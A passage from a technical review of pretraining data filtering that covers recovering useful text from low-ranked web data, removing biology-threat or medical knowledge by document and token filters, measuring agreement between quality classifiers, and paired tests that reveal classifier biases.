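Discarded text can be worse than kept text on average and still contain a lot of good text. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) looked for such good text in a private Amazon web corpus that three classifiers together had sorted into 200 quality levels. Conventional training mixes rely mainly on level 200, use levels 191–199 less and often discard levels 150–190.

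The team labelled documents for 14 properties. Twelve came from an earlier taxonomy, and the two new ones were how quickly a document goes out of date and how closely it is tied to one culture. Qwen 2.5 32B labelled 14 million documents for the new properties, and smaller models learned to reproduce the labels. The team tested each property separately in small training runs, then tested 12 combinations of the best ones. The best combination kept documents that were at high-school level or above, contained at least intermediate reasoning and would not go out of date. It retained 10.3% of levels 191–199.

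The next table shows answer loss, which is lower when a model predicts the correct answer better, on two sets of mathematics problems. (The figures for unfiltered levels 191–200 follow from the percentage changes in the paper.)

| Training text | GSM8K | Minerva MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Level 200, unfiltered | 107 | 265 |
| Levels 191–199, unfiltered | 111 | 287 |
| Levels 191–199, taxonomy filter | 104 | 236 |
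| Levels 150–190, unfiltered | 153 | 409 |
| Levels 150–190, taxonomy filter | 126 | 301 |

In the unfiltered rows, text with lower scores gave worse models, which supports the original classifiers. But the filtered part of levels 150–190 beat unfiltered level 200 on two programming benchmarks, with answer losses 12.3% and 11.1% lower. On mathematics, filtering improved the results greatly, but they still trailed level 200. A developer who trained only on the unfiltered text from levels 150–190 would conclude that all of it should be discarded, and would miss the part that is useful for programming.

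Some of the advantage over level 200 comes from an uneven comparison, because the taxonomy filter did not run on level 200 here. When Varshney and colleagues also removed time-sensitive text from level 200, its results improved. The gains are also measured in loss, and accuracy may not improve as much.

The new filter removes a great deal of news, because news and editorials make up 89% of the most time-sensitive text. None of the five benchmarks tests knowledge of current events, so they can't show whether the filter reduces it. On MMLU, filtered text from levels 191–199 had a loss about 4% higher than level 200.

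Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar recovery in a working pipeline. Poolside, which builds models for programming, filtered strictly for its first Laguna model and found that it was repeating its best text too often. For the second, it combined several labels, including educational value, information density and commercial bias, into one score. Filtering by this score removes 25.8% of web documents but recovers about 34% of the high-quality documents that the earlier rules and word-based classifiers had excluded.

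The 34% figure is a count of documents, not a training result. Recovered documents only become eligible for sampling, and those with low scores are sampled less often. The figure also depends on how Poolside decides which documents are high quality. If Poolside uses the new score to decide, the figure mainly measures how much the old and new filters disagree.

### Deep Ignorance: removing a subject on purpose

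When researchers deliberately remove a subject from the training data, they know beforehand what the model will lose, unlike in the studies described so far. They can then check whether general benchmarks reveal the loss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is relevant to such threats but fairly harmless in itself.

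The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from research papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need another check, so they stay in the corpus. The second stage is a small classifier that decides which of the remaining documents to remove. It was trained on about 198,000 documents labelled by experts or by Llama. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

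The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens, the final phase, included more scientific text and more questions and answers. The team left the data for one model unfiltered. For some of the others, it used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. For the rest, it added the classifier in one or both phases. The team repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

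| Filter | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the models rated each answer separately, without seeing the list of choices, the blocklist lowered their accuracy to the level of random guessing (25%), while their general average fell by only half a point. With the choices visible, they still did better than chance, perhaps because they could spot likely answers without knowing the subject. The team had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

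Two of the filtered models have a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but this is poor evidence that filtering helped. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The score on it rose from 47.1% to 54.1%.

The general scores also didn't show that the filters removed a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The version that also used the classifier still removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

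The filtered models answered questions about the removed subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A developer checking for lost knowledge therefore needs questions that the model must answer from memory.

### Removing medical knowledge token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from FineWeb-Edu while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared filtering out whole medical documents with filtering out only the medical tokens within documents. To filter tokens, they either let the model read the medical tokens without learning to predict them or replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

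To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens with weaker activations. The researchers then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels, because running the original method over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

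Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less harm to biology ability. The largest models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but the models showed no noticeable loss on other subjects outside medicine. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The largest model trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

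### What label noise did to the medical filter

The classifier agreed with the original labels on 89% of tokens. To see how much further errors would matter, Rathi and Radford flipped its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

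Flipping 10% of the classifier's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first small increases in error made the filter much less effective, and further increases had less effect. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text could compensate for a poor classifier. But it also harmed performance on other subjects, and the models had to be large enough to learn those subjects from the remaining text.

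This is partly reassuring for a developer worried about losing a subject by accident. Random errors let some text on every subject through, and the models evidently learned from it. Eliminating a subject probably requires errors concentrated on it, such as those caused by systematic bias or tampering.

The researchers also trained classifiers on labels from a much weaker classifier. The new classifier was better than the weaker one at classifying tokens but worse at classifying documents. Filters like FineWeb-Edu's score whole documents, so their developers should not count on the classifier to correct its annotator's mistakes.

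### Why general scores barely move

The arithmetic of averages explains why benchmarks can miss a lost subject. If subject *i* has weight *w*ᵢ in an average and its score changes by *d*ᵢ, the average changes by

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

If MMLU's 57 subjects have equal weight, a 12-point fall in one subject, about as large as the fall on WMDP-Bio with hidden choices, lowers the average by 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, a developer would need more than 170 runs per filter to distinguish a difference that small from chance. A separate test of the affected subject could show a 12-point fall with very few runs, if it had enough questions.

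Loss on held-out text can be even more misleading. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of its tokens. Compared with a model trained on everything, its loss on correct answers was 1.27 higher for medical questions, 0.44 higher for biology and 0.03 higher for general subjects. Yet its loss on held-out general web text was 0.02 lower. The held-out documents had passed the same filter, so they contained little of the kind of text that had been removed.

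To avoid this, developers can draw held-out text from the pool before filtering and report the loss for each subject, including neighbouring ones such as biology. They still have to think of the right subjects, which is harder when an adversary has chosen what to remove.

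## Do independent quality classifiers agree?

Developers can check quality classifiers from different teams against each other, because when one keeps a document that the other rejects, one of them may be wrong. This only requires running both classifiers on the same documents, which takes far less compute than an ablation run. How well the classifiers seem to agree depends heavily on the measure.

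### Four measures of agreement

Let *a* be the share of documents both classifiers keep, *b* the share only the first keeps, *c* the share only the second keeps, and *d* the share both reject.

- Raw agreement is the share of documents on which they make the same decision, *a* + *d*.
- Cohen's kappa is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the raw agreement and *e* is the agreement that two unrelated classifiers with the same retention rates would reach by chance, (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*).
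- The overlap of the kept sets, or Jaccard index, is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*).
- Rank correlation ignores thresholds and compares the order in which the classifiers put all the documents. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of document pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Suppose two classifiers each keep 10% of all documents, and 3% of all documents are kept by both. Each classifier keeps another 7% that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 83%. Raw agreement is 3% + 83% = 86%. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22. The overlap, which is the share of documents kept by at least one classifier that both keep, is 3 / 17, or 18%. The table shows how these measures change with the share that both keep.

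| Share both keep | Raw agreement | Kappa | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | −0.11 | 0% |
| 1% (chance) | 82% | 0.00 | 5% |
| 3% | 86% | 0.22 | 18% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.44 | 33% |
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Raw agreement makes selective filters look more alike than they are, because most of it comes from documents that both reject. Two filters that each keep 10% of documents agree on at least 80% of documents, even if they keep none in common. For filters that each keep 1%, the minimum is 98%. Kappa and overlap (the documents both filters keep, as a share of those either keeps) avoid this problem but are hard to interpret when retention rates differ. If one filter keeps 8% of documents and the other 30%, the overlap cannot exceed 27%.

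### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM on one crawl snapshot

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 1.15 million, or 10.1%. DCLM's classifier chose 22% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu's selection, and FineWeb-Edu's chose 16% of those in DCLM's.

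Kappa also depends on how many documents both classifiers rejected. In a wider test on 13 snapshots, they kept 8% and 11% of tokens. If they kept similar shares of documents here, the snapshot held roughly 65 million documents, raw agreement was about 84%, kappa was about 0.10, and their selections overlapped about twice as much as they would have by chance. The guardrail models in the toxicity audit agreed much more closely, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.60, though on very different text.

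Su and colleagues also listed the 1,000 web domains from which each classifier kept the most documents, and 368 domains were on both lists. Encyclopaedias and dictionaries rank high for FineWeb-Edu, while LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site rank high for DCLM. The number of documents kept can differ a lot even for a shared domain. DCLM's classifier kept 65,000 documents from Stack Exchange, while FineWeb-Edu's kept 18,000.

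Some larger studies compare classifiers with hand-written rules. On the 13 snapshots, standard rules removed 18% of the tokens in documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 3 or higher. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters and found that exempting these documents from the rules raised MMLU from 54.1 to 57.5 and left the average of the other tests almost unchanged (60.9 before, 60.6 after). The rules had therefore been removing useful text.

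Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a bigger conflict between filters. The company started with 97 billion web documents after exact deduplication and selected pages about mathematics, code and science with separate filters for each field. Common rules from an older dataset, MassiveWeb, would have removed 80% to 88% of the selected tokens in each field, or about 1.8 trillion in total.

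### High rank correlations can hide large disagreements

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that had each learned to tell reference datasets from ordinary web text in one group of languages. They ranked French web pages with each classifier and compared the ranking with that of a classifier trained only on French. Some classifiers used the same reference datasets as the French one, and others used an extended collection.

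| Training languages | Spearman correlation, same datasets | Spearman correlation, extended datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Uralic | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Nordic | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Germanic | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Slavic | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Romance, without French | | 0.71 |

A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as the French classifier did, putting about 85% of pairs in the same order. But even with a correlation this high, two classifiers can still disagree about which pages to keep. If their scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.88 means that their top tenths share about two thirds of their documents, so about half of the documents in either top tenth are in both. The classifiers can also rank individual pages very differently. Among more than 330 million pages, the French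 classifier ranked an online shop's empty shopping basket about 6 millionth, easily high enough to keep if the top 10% are retained, while the Nordic classifier ranked it about 321 millionth.

Rank correlation is most useful for recognising when classifiers disagree only because their scales differ. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, trained three classifiers, one each on labels from Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The classifiers' rankings correlated above 0.87, but the one trained on Gemma's labels consistently gave higher scores than the one trained on Llama's. If all three used a threshold of 3, they would disagree about many pages that they rank similarly. The team therefore set a separate threshold for each classifier, at the same percentile of its scores.

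### What disagreement can mean

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers disagree partly because they were trained to identify different things. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned to predict the scores Llama gave text for educational value, while DCLM's learned to recognise text like the instructions and answers in the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and on the science questions in ARC and OpenBookQA, and models trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. Training on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM gave scores close to those from the better dataset on nearly every test, as one would expect if each classifier finds useful text that the other misses.

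Two classifiers may choose different text even when they lead to similar benchmark averages. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a classifier trained on data like DCLM's led to an average score of 51.37%, and one based on Llama's scores led to 51.28%.

If two classifiers are supposed to apply the same criteria, every disagreement is an error by one of them. If they disagree on a share *D* of documents, their error rates add up to at least *D*. In the worked example *D* is 14%, so at least one classifier is wrong on 7% of documents or more. Agreement doesn't show that the classifiers are right, because both can make the same mistake.

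Many of these errors are borderline cases. Godey and colleagues found that their classifier mostly confused neighbouring labels, such as medium and high. The random choice of training examples also matters. When Turki and colleagues retrained their French classifier on a different random sample, the average score of models trained on the data it selected changed by 0.8 points. Developers can train their own classifier on two random samples and measure how much the two versions disagree before looking for other reasons why it disagrees with someone else's.

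One classifier is more likely to be at fault when the disagreements have something in common. Turki and colleagues noticed a page of grammatical French nonsense that scored 0.996 with the French classifier but 0.020 with one trained on many languages. They then generated thousands of nonsense documents to test whether this was a general weakness. The multilingual classifier was clearly better at rejecting them in French, only slightly better in Spanish and no better in Chinese. The list of domains that rank high only for FineWeb-Edu includes one whose name advertises wholesale Adidas shoes, which looks more like an error than a different definition of educational content.

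### Three Arabic classifiers against human labels

Human labels can show which classifier is right, which comparing classifiers with each other cannot. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) tested three Arabic classifiers on 100 pages that human annotators had labelled as high or low quality. Half came from WET files, Common Crawl's already extracted text, which often includes menus and advertisements. The team extracted the other half from the original pages with Trafilatura, which gives cleaner text.

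| Classifier | Accuracy, WET | F1, WET | Accuracy, Trafilatura | F1, Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0% | 58% | 16% |
| B | 92% | 0% | 70% | 55% |
| C | 56% | 21% | 92% | 92% |

The counts can be worked out from the percentages because there were only 50 pages of each kind. Three of the WET pages were good. A rejected all 50 pages, and B kept only one, which was bad. A and B therefore agreed on 49 of the 50 pages, but both missed all three good ones, and their kappa is zero. C kept all three good pages but had the lowest accuracy because it also kept 22 bad ones.

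Of the Trafilatura pages, 23 were good. A found two of them, B nine and C 22. The sample is small, but these differences are too large to be mainly luck. A and B likely missed so many because both were trained with WET text as their examples of low quality, so they may have learned to reject the format.

### Keeping what any classifier likes, or only what all like

Developers with several classifiers can take the union of their selections, which finds more good text, or require agreement, which lets less bad text through. Su and colleagues took the union because they wanted enough text to train on 15 trillion tokens without much repetition. They combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own, trained on educational scores from Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, and gave each document the highest of its three scores. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each selection. The average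 in the table's fourth column excludes SocialIQA.

| Classifier | Tokens kept | Average of nine tests | Average of eight tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 60.6 | 55.4 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Trained on Mixtral's scores | 9% | 58.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 |
| Trained on Nemotron's scores | 14% | 58.0 | 61.0 | 54.9 |
| Union of DCLM and the last two | 25% | 59.4 | 61.1 | 56.4 |

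The union has the highest average on nine tests, but its lead over DCLM comes from SocialIQA. DCLM's model scored 33.9% on that test, about the same as random guessing, although another model the same team trained on DCLM data scored 45.6%. Without SocialIQA, DCLM leads by 0.4 points. The better argument for the union is that it kept more than twice as much text as DCLM's classifier with little or no loss in quality.

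Ali and colleagues instead kept a document only if all three of their classifiers scored it above the 60th percentile, or above the 70th in a stricter version. They trained 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages and compared them with models trained on FineWeb2, which is filtered with rules. The looser version kept 4.8% more tokens than FineWeb2 and improved final benchmark results by 4.6%. The stricter one kept 15.8% fewer tokens and improved them by 7.2%. Both improvements are relative changes in the probability of correct answers, not points of accuracy. The comparison with rules shows that the filter works, but not how much of the gain comes from requiring the classifiers to agree.

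The two methods are also vulnerable to different faults. With a union, one faulty classifier can let in bad documents even if the others reject them. If all three must accept a document, one faulty classifier can remove good documents, such as those in a dialect it is biased against. Requiring two votes out of three limits both risks, provided the classifiers do not share the fault.

### Why classifiers with shared ancestry agree too easily

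Classifiers often share faults because developers build them from the same parts. Suppose each of two classifiers is wrong on 10% of documents. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% and they agree on 82%. Now suppose both were trained on the same annotator's labels, and each copies its errors on the same 8% of documents and adds 2% of its own. They now agree on 96% of documents, although neither is more accurate, and both are wrong on 8%. Requiring a third classifier trained on that annotator's labels to agree would barely help.

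In the test by Turki and colleagues, for all six language groups with both versions, the classifier that shared the French classifier's reference datasets agreed with it better. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.71 for the last classifier in the table, and more than half of that drop appears as soon as the datasets change, with French still included. The team thought that including Spanish and Italian but not French might have confused the last classifier, but this could explain only the rest of the drop. The team also warns that the high correlations may partly reflect formatting that the datasets share, such as Wikipedia's layout, rather than quality.

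A shared embedding model causes the same problem even if the annotators are unrelated. The three classifiers from Ali and colleagues have annotators from different companies, but one embedding model converts each page into the numbers that all three use as input. If that model gives a good and a bad page nearly the same numbers, none of the classifiers can distinguish them. The classifiers did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model was trained on little text in those languages, and a vote among the classifiers cannot fix this. The annotators also all used FineWeb-Edu's prompt, so they share its definition of quality. The two classifiers that Su and colleagues trained also share an embedding model, as well as 460,000 training documents.

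Developers can look for shared errors by comparing classifiers' agreement with each other to their agreement with human labels. If the classifiers agree with each other much more than with the human labels, they probably share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that grade answers, and its subtitle describes them as "Wrong in the Same Places".

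### Sending disagreements to human annotators

Documents on which two classifiers disagree are worth having people read, because they contain far more classification errors than a random sample. Developers can sample separately from the documents that only the first classifier keeps and those that only the second keeps, without telling annotators which classifier kept each one. Training annotators also matters. When Ali and colleagues ran a pilot without training, some annotators misunderstood the written guidelines. After training, at least two of three annotators gave the same score on a 0-to-5 scale to 78.5% of documents.

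Reflection AI repeatedly retrained its classifiers for mathematics, code and science pages, using examples where they disagreed with larger judge models. Human annotators should check a sample of such examples before the retraining, because the judge may be wrong.

The sample should also include documents on which the classifiers agree, because errors they share appear only in those documents. The next table continues the worked example with invented results from human annotators.

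| Decision | Share of pool | Share that meets the criteria | Good documents, as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Only the first keeps | 7% | 60% | 4.2% |
| Only the second keeps | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |
| Both reject | 83% | 2% | 1.7% |

The first classifier is right more often when the two disagree. Keeping every document that either classifier accepts would retain 84% of the good documents, but 47% of what was kept would be unwanted. Requiring both to accept a document would cut the unwanted share to 10% but retain only 25% of the good documents. Both classifiers reject about 16% of the good documents, and a developer who read only the disagreements would never see them.

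## How can a classifier be tested with paired inputs?

A paired test runs a classifier on two versions of a document that differ in one respect, such as the names in it, and compares the results. If the classifier's decision changes when only the names change, the names are the cause. Disagreement between two classifiers, by contrast, suggests that one of them is wrong but rarely shows why.

Natural text seldom allows such a clear conclusion. For example, *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove web pages in African American English than pages in mainstream English, but the African American English pages were also about a third shorter on average. The flag rates by identity group in the toxicity audit by Stranisci and colleagues have a similar weakness.

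### Three kinds of behavioural test

Software engineers often test a program by checking its output on chosen inputs, without looking at the code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this practice to language models with a method called CheckList. CheckList has three kinds of test, two of which use paired inputs. The table shows results for Google's commercial sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

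| Kind of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple case with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 54.2% |
| Edit that should leave the decision unchanged | Replace one place name with another in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Edit that should move the score in a known direction | Add "You are lame", which should not make the score more positive | 34.6% |

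CheckList describes minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation tests. The last two compare a classifier's outputs on paired inputs, so they don't need labelled documents and a developer can run them on any text from the pool. To avoid counting trivial changes, Ribeiro and colleagues ignored shifts of 0.1 or less in the classifier's probability or score.

One of their results shows that an accuracy figure can hide a fault. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a small language model, correctly classified 92.7% of the film reviews in a standard benchmark, and 91.5% of those that contained a negation. But it failed 84.8% of simple cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The same classifier made no errors on short, clearly positive or negative sentences about airlines, so the change of subject from films does not explain the failures. It had probably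 learned shortcuts that work on most negations in film reviews.

### HateCheck's 29 functions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a suite of this kind for classifiers that detect hate speech. They collected 59 candidate functions (things a classifier should get right) from earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29, all with clear right answers. Eighteen cover kinds of hateful statement, and 11 cover harmless statements that resemble them, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it.

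The team wrote short statements for each function, mostly from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators checked every statement. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the team dropped it and all other statements from the same template. This left 3,728 statements.

Perspective, a Google moderation tool, had the best overall accuracy of the four classifiers tested, at 76.6%. But it correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless statements that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial tool, scored 96.2% on the same statements, but only because it labelled nearly everything as harmless, and it caught only 9.0% of the hateful statements. A test suite for a quality classifier similarly needs both pages that should pass and pages that should fail. Otherwise, a classifier that rejects everything could do well on it.

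### Rewriting web pages in the style of an encyclopedia

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports a paired test of quality classifiers. The researchers drew 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two classifiers that Su and colleagues had trained on educational scores from Mixtral and Nemotron.

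| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Trained on Mixtral's scores | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Trained on Nemotron's scores | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold of 3 and comes from the body of *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. The abstract gives a figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the body gives that figure for the classifier trained on Mixtral's scores. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of FineWeb. These figures leave out any pages that passed before rewriting and failed afterwards, so the total number of changed decisions may be higher.

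FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest rise in mean score but not the fewest reversals, so developers need to measure both. In a further test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, its mean score rose in every area.

The researchers also checked whether the problem began with the annotator, Llama 3.1 70B. Three master's students each rated the same 100 pages, using the prompt that FineWeb-Edu's developers gave to Llama. Their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. This suggests that Llama is too generous, but 0.77 is not an estimate for the whole pool because of how the researchers chose the pages. They took pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, then sampled evenly across Llama's scores. High scores are rare in the pool, so the sample has an unusually large share of high-scoring pages, which Llama is most likely to have overrated.

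### Did the rewrites leave quality unchanged?

A reversed decision is an error only if both versions deserve the same decision. FineWeb-Edu's criteria include coherence and a clear writing style, so a rewrite that tidies up a muddled page can deserve a higher score. The rewrites also did not always follow the prompt. One page offered a classroom activity about binary code, and its rewrite added a final sentence recommending the activity to educators.

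Other cases look like real errors. An informal review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 when the rewrite put it in the third person and added a heading. The new score rounds to 3, high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu, although the review still taught nothing from a school curriculum.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the effect of an intended change from the side effects of rewriting. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's answers, often to guide its training. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote film reviews that started with a vowel so that they started with a consonant, and vice versa. One review full of typos started with a vowel and scored −7.6. Its rewrite started with a consonant and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the higher score doesn't show that the reward model penalizes initial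 vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

Reber and colleagues therefore compare the first rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any corrections it always makes cancel out. The method assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add the same amount to the score in both versions. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

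The encyclopedia experiment compared rewrites only with originals, so its results combine the effects of style and tidying. Turning the encyclopedia-style pages back into informal ones and comparing the two sets would help separate these effects. Human annotators could also score both versions without knowing which is which. If they rated the rewrites 0.2 points higher and the classifier rated them 0.3 points higher, only the 0.1-point difference would suggest bias in the classifier.

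### Swapping the group a sentence mentions

Changing one word has fewer side effects than rewriting a page. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers on the 421 HateCheck templates that have a version for each of the seven groups HateCheck covers. They asked each model for a label and a short reason. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 95% on HateCheck.

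For each group *g*, Wang and Song calculated an excess error,

Δ_*g* = average over templates of (*e*_*g* − mean error for the other six groups),

where *e*_*g* is 1 if the model is wrong about that group's version and 0 if it is right. The wording is identical within a template, so differences in how people write about each group cannot affect the result.

| Model | Hateful templates with different decisions across groups | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
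|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Röttger and colleagues had found the same weakness in an older classifier, which correctly classified 35% of the statements about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups. If a developer used Hy4 to remove hateful text from a corpus, more hate against women would remain than an accuracy of 96% suggests.

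Hy4's stated reasons help to describe the fault. It missed 30 statements about women that it labelled correctly when they were about other groups. In 22 of these cases, it described the statement about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same words were about another group. For example, it called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of one individual, but called the version about trans people hate speech. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision, so this pattern needs further investigation before it can be treated as the cause.

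One possible remedy was to add HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, since the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition does not mention immigration status. A developer who changes a prompt to improve results for one group should therefore rerun the tests for all groups.

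GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the statements were worded identically except for the group named, the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the apparent bias came from slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

These percentages may not carry over to web pages. HateCheck's statements average nine words, and one changed word matters less in a long document.

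### A filter that prefers masculine translations

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested models that developers use to filter translated sentence pairs by quality. The test used English sentences that do not reveal a person's gender. Professional translators wrote a masculine and a feminine translation of each, both correct and differing only in the gendered words. At a typical threshold of 0.8, one model kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations but 63% of the feminine ones, so in at least 12% of pairs it kept the masculine version and rejected the feminine one.

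Equal scores can mean that a classifier is insensitive to an edit rather than unbiased, so a suite should include edits that ought to change the score as well as edits that ought not to. Zaranis and colleagues also tested sentences where the preceding context showed which gender was correct. A method that prompted the language model Mistral 7B for scores gave the right and the wrong translation the same score 85% of the time. It had looked unbiased in the first test largely because gendered words hardly affected its scores.

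### What pairs add to ordinary accuracy

Researchers often count a pair as correct only if the classifier is right about both versions. Wang and Song found that the share of correct pairs can mostly be predicted from accuracy on single items. If errors on the two versions are independent, that share is the product of the two accuracies. On film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment, DeepSeek was right about 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. The product is 87.9%, and the observed share was 87.7%. Across all the models and sets of pairs, the product and the observed share differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

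Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, had already shown that a model's accuracy tightly limits this figure. Suppose a model correctly answers 130 of the 200 inputs in 100 pairs. Anywhere from 30 to 65 pairs could be fully correct, but if the right answers fall at random, the number will usually be close to 42. They suggest reporting how a model's number compares with the distribution expected from random placement.

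Pairs are useful for showing whether a classifier's errors occur together. A classifier can make the same decision on both versions of an input and be wrong both times. Hy4 showed some of this pattern on HateCheck pairs that should have the same label, many of which consist of a statement and a misspelled version of it. Its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.55, because it often missed both. Checking only whether its decisions matched would hide those errors, so a test suite also needs cases with known answers.

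### An example suite for a quality classifier

The suite below tests a classifier that, like FineWeb-Edu's, should keep pages useful for teaching in schools. Each row describes a pair of inputs that should get the same decision.

| What varies | The two versions | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | An explanation of fractions in mainstream English and in African American English | Facts, order and length |
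| Names | A word problem about Emma and one about Nneka | Everything else |
| Formatting | A lesson with headings and lists, and the same lesson in plain paragraphs | Wording |
| Political side | Accounts of how two rival parties choose their candidates | Tone, detail and accuracy |
| Country | Lessons about a major river in Norway and one in Kenya | Depth, length and accuracy |

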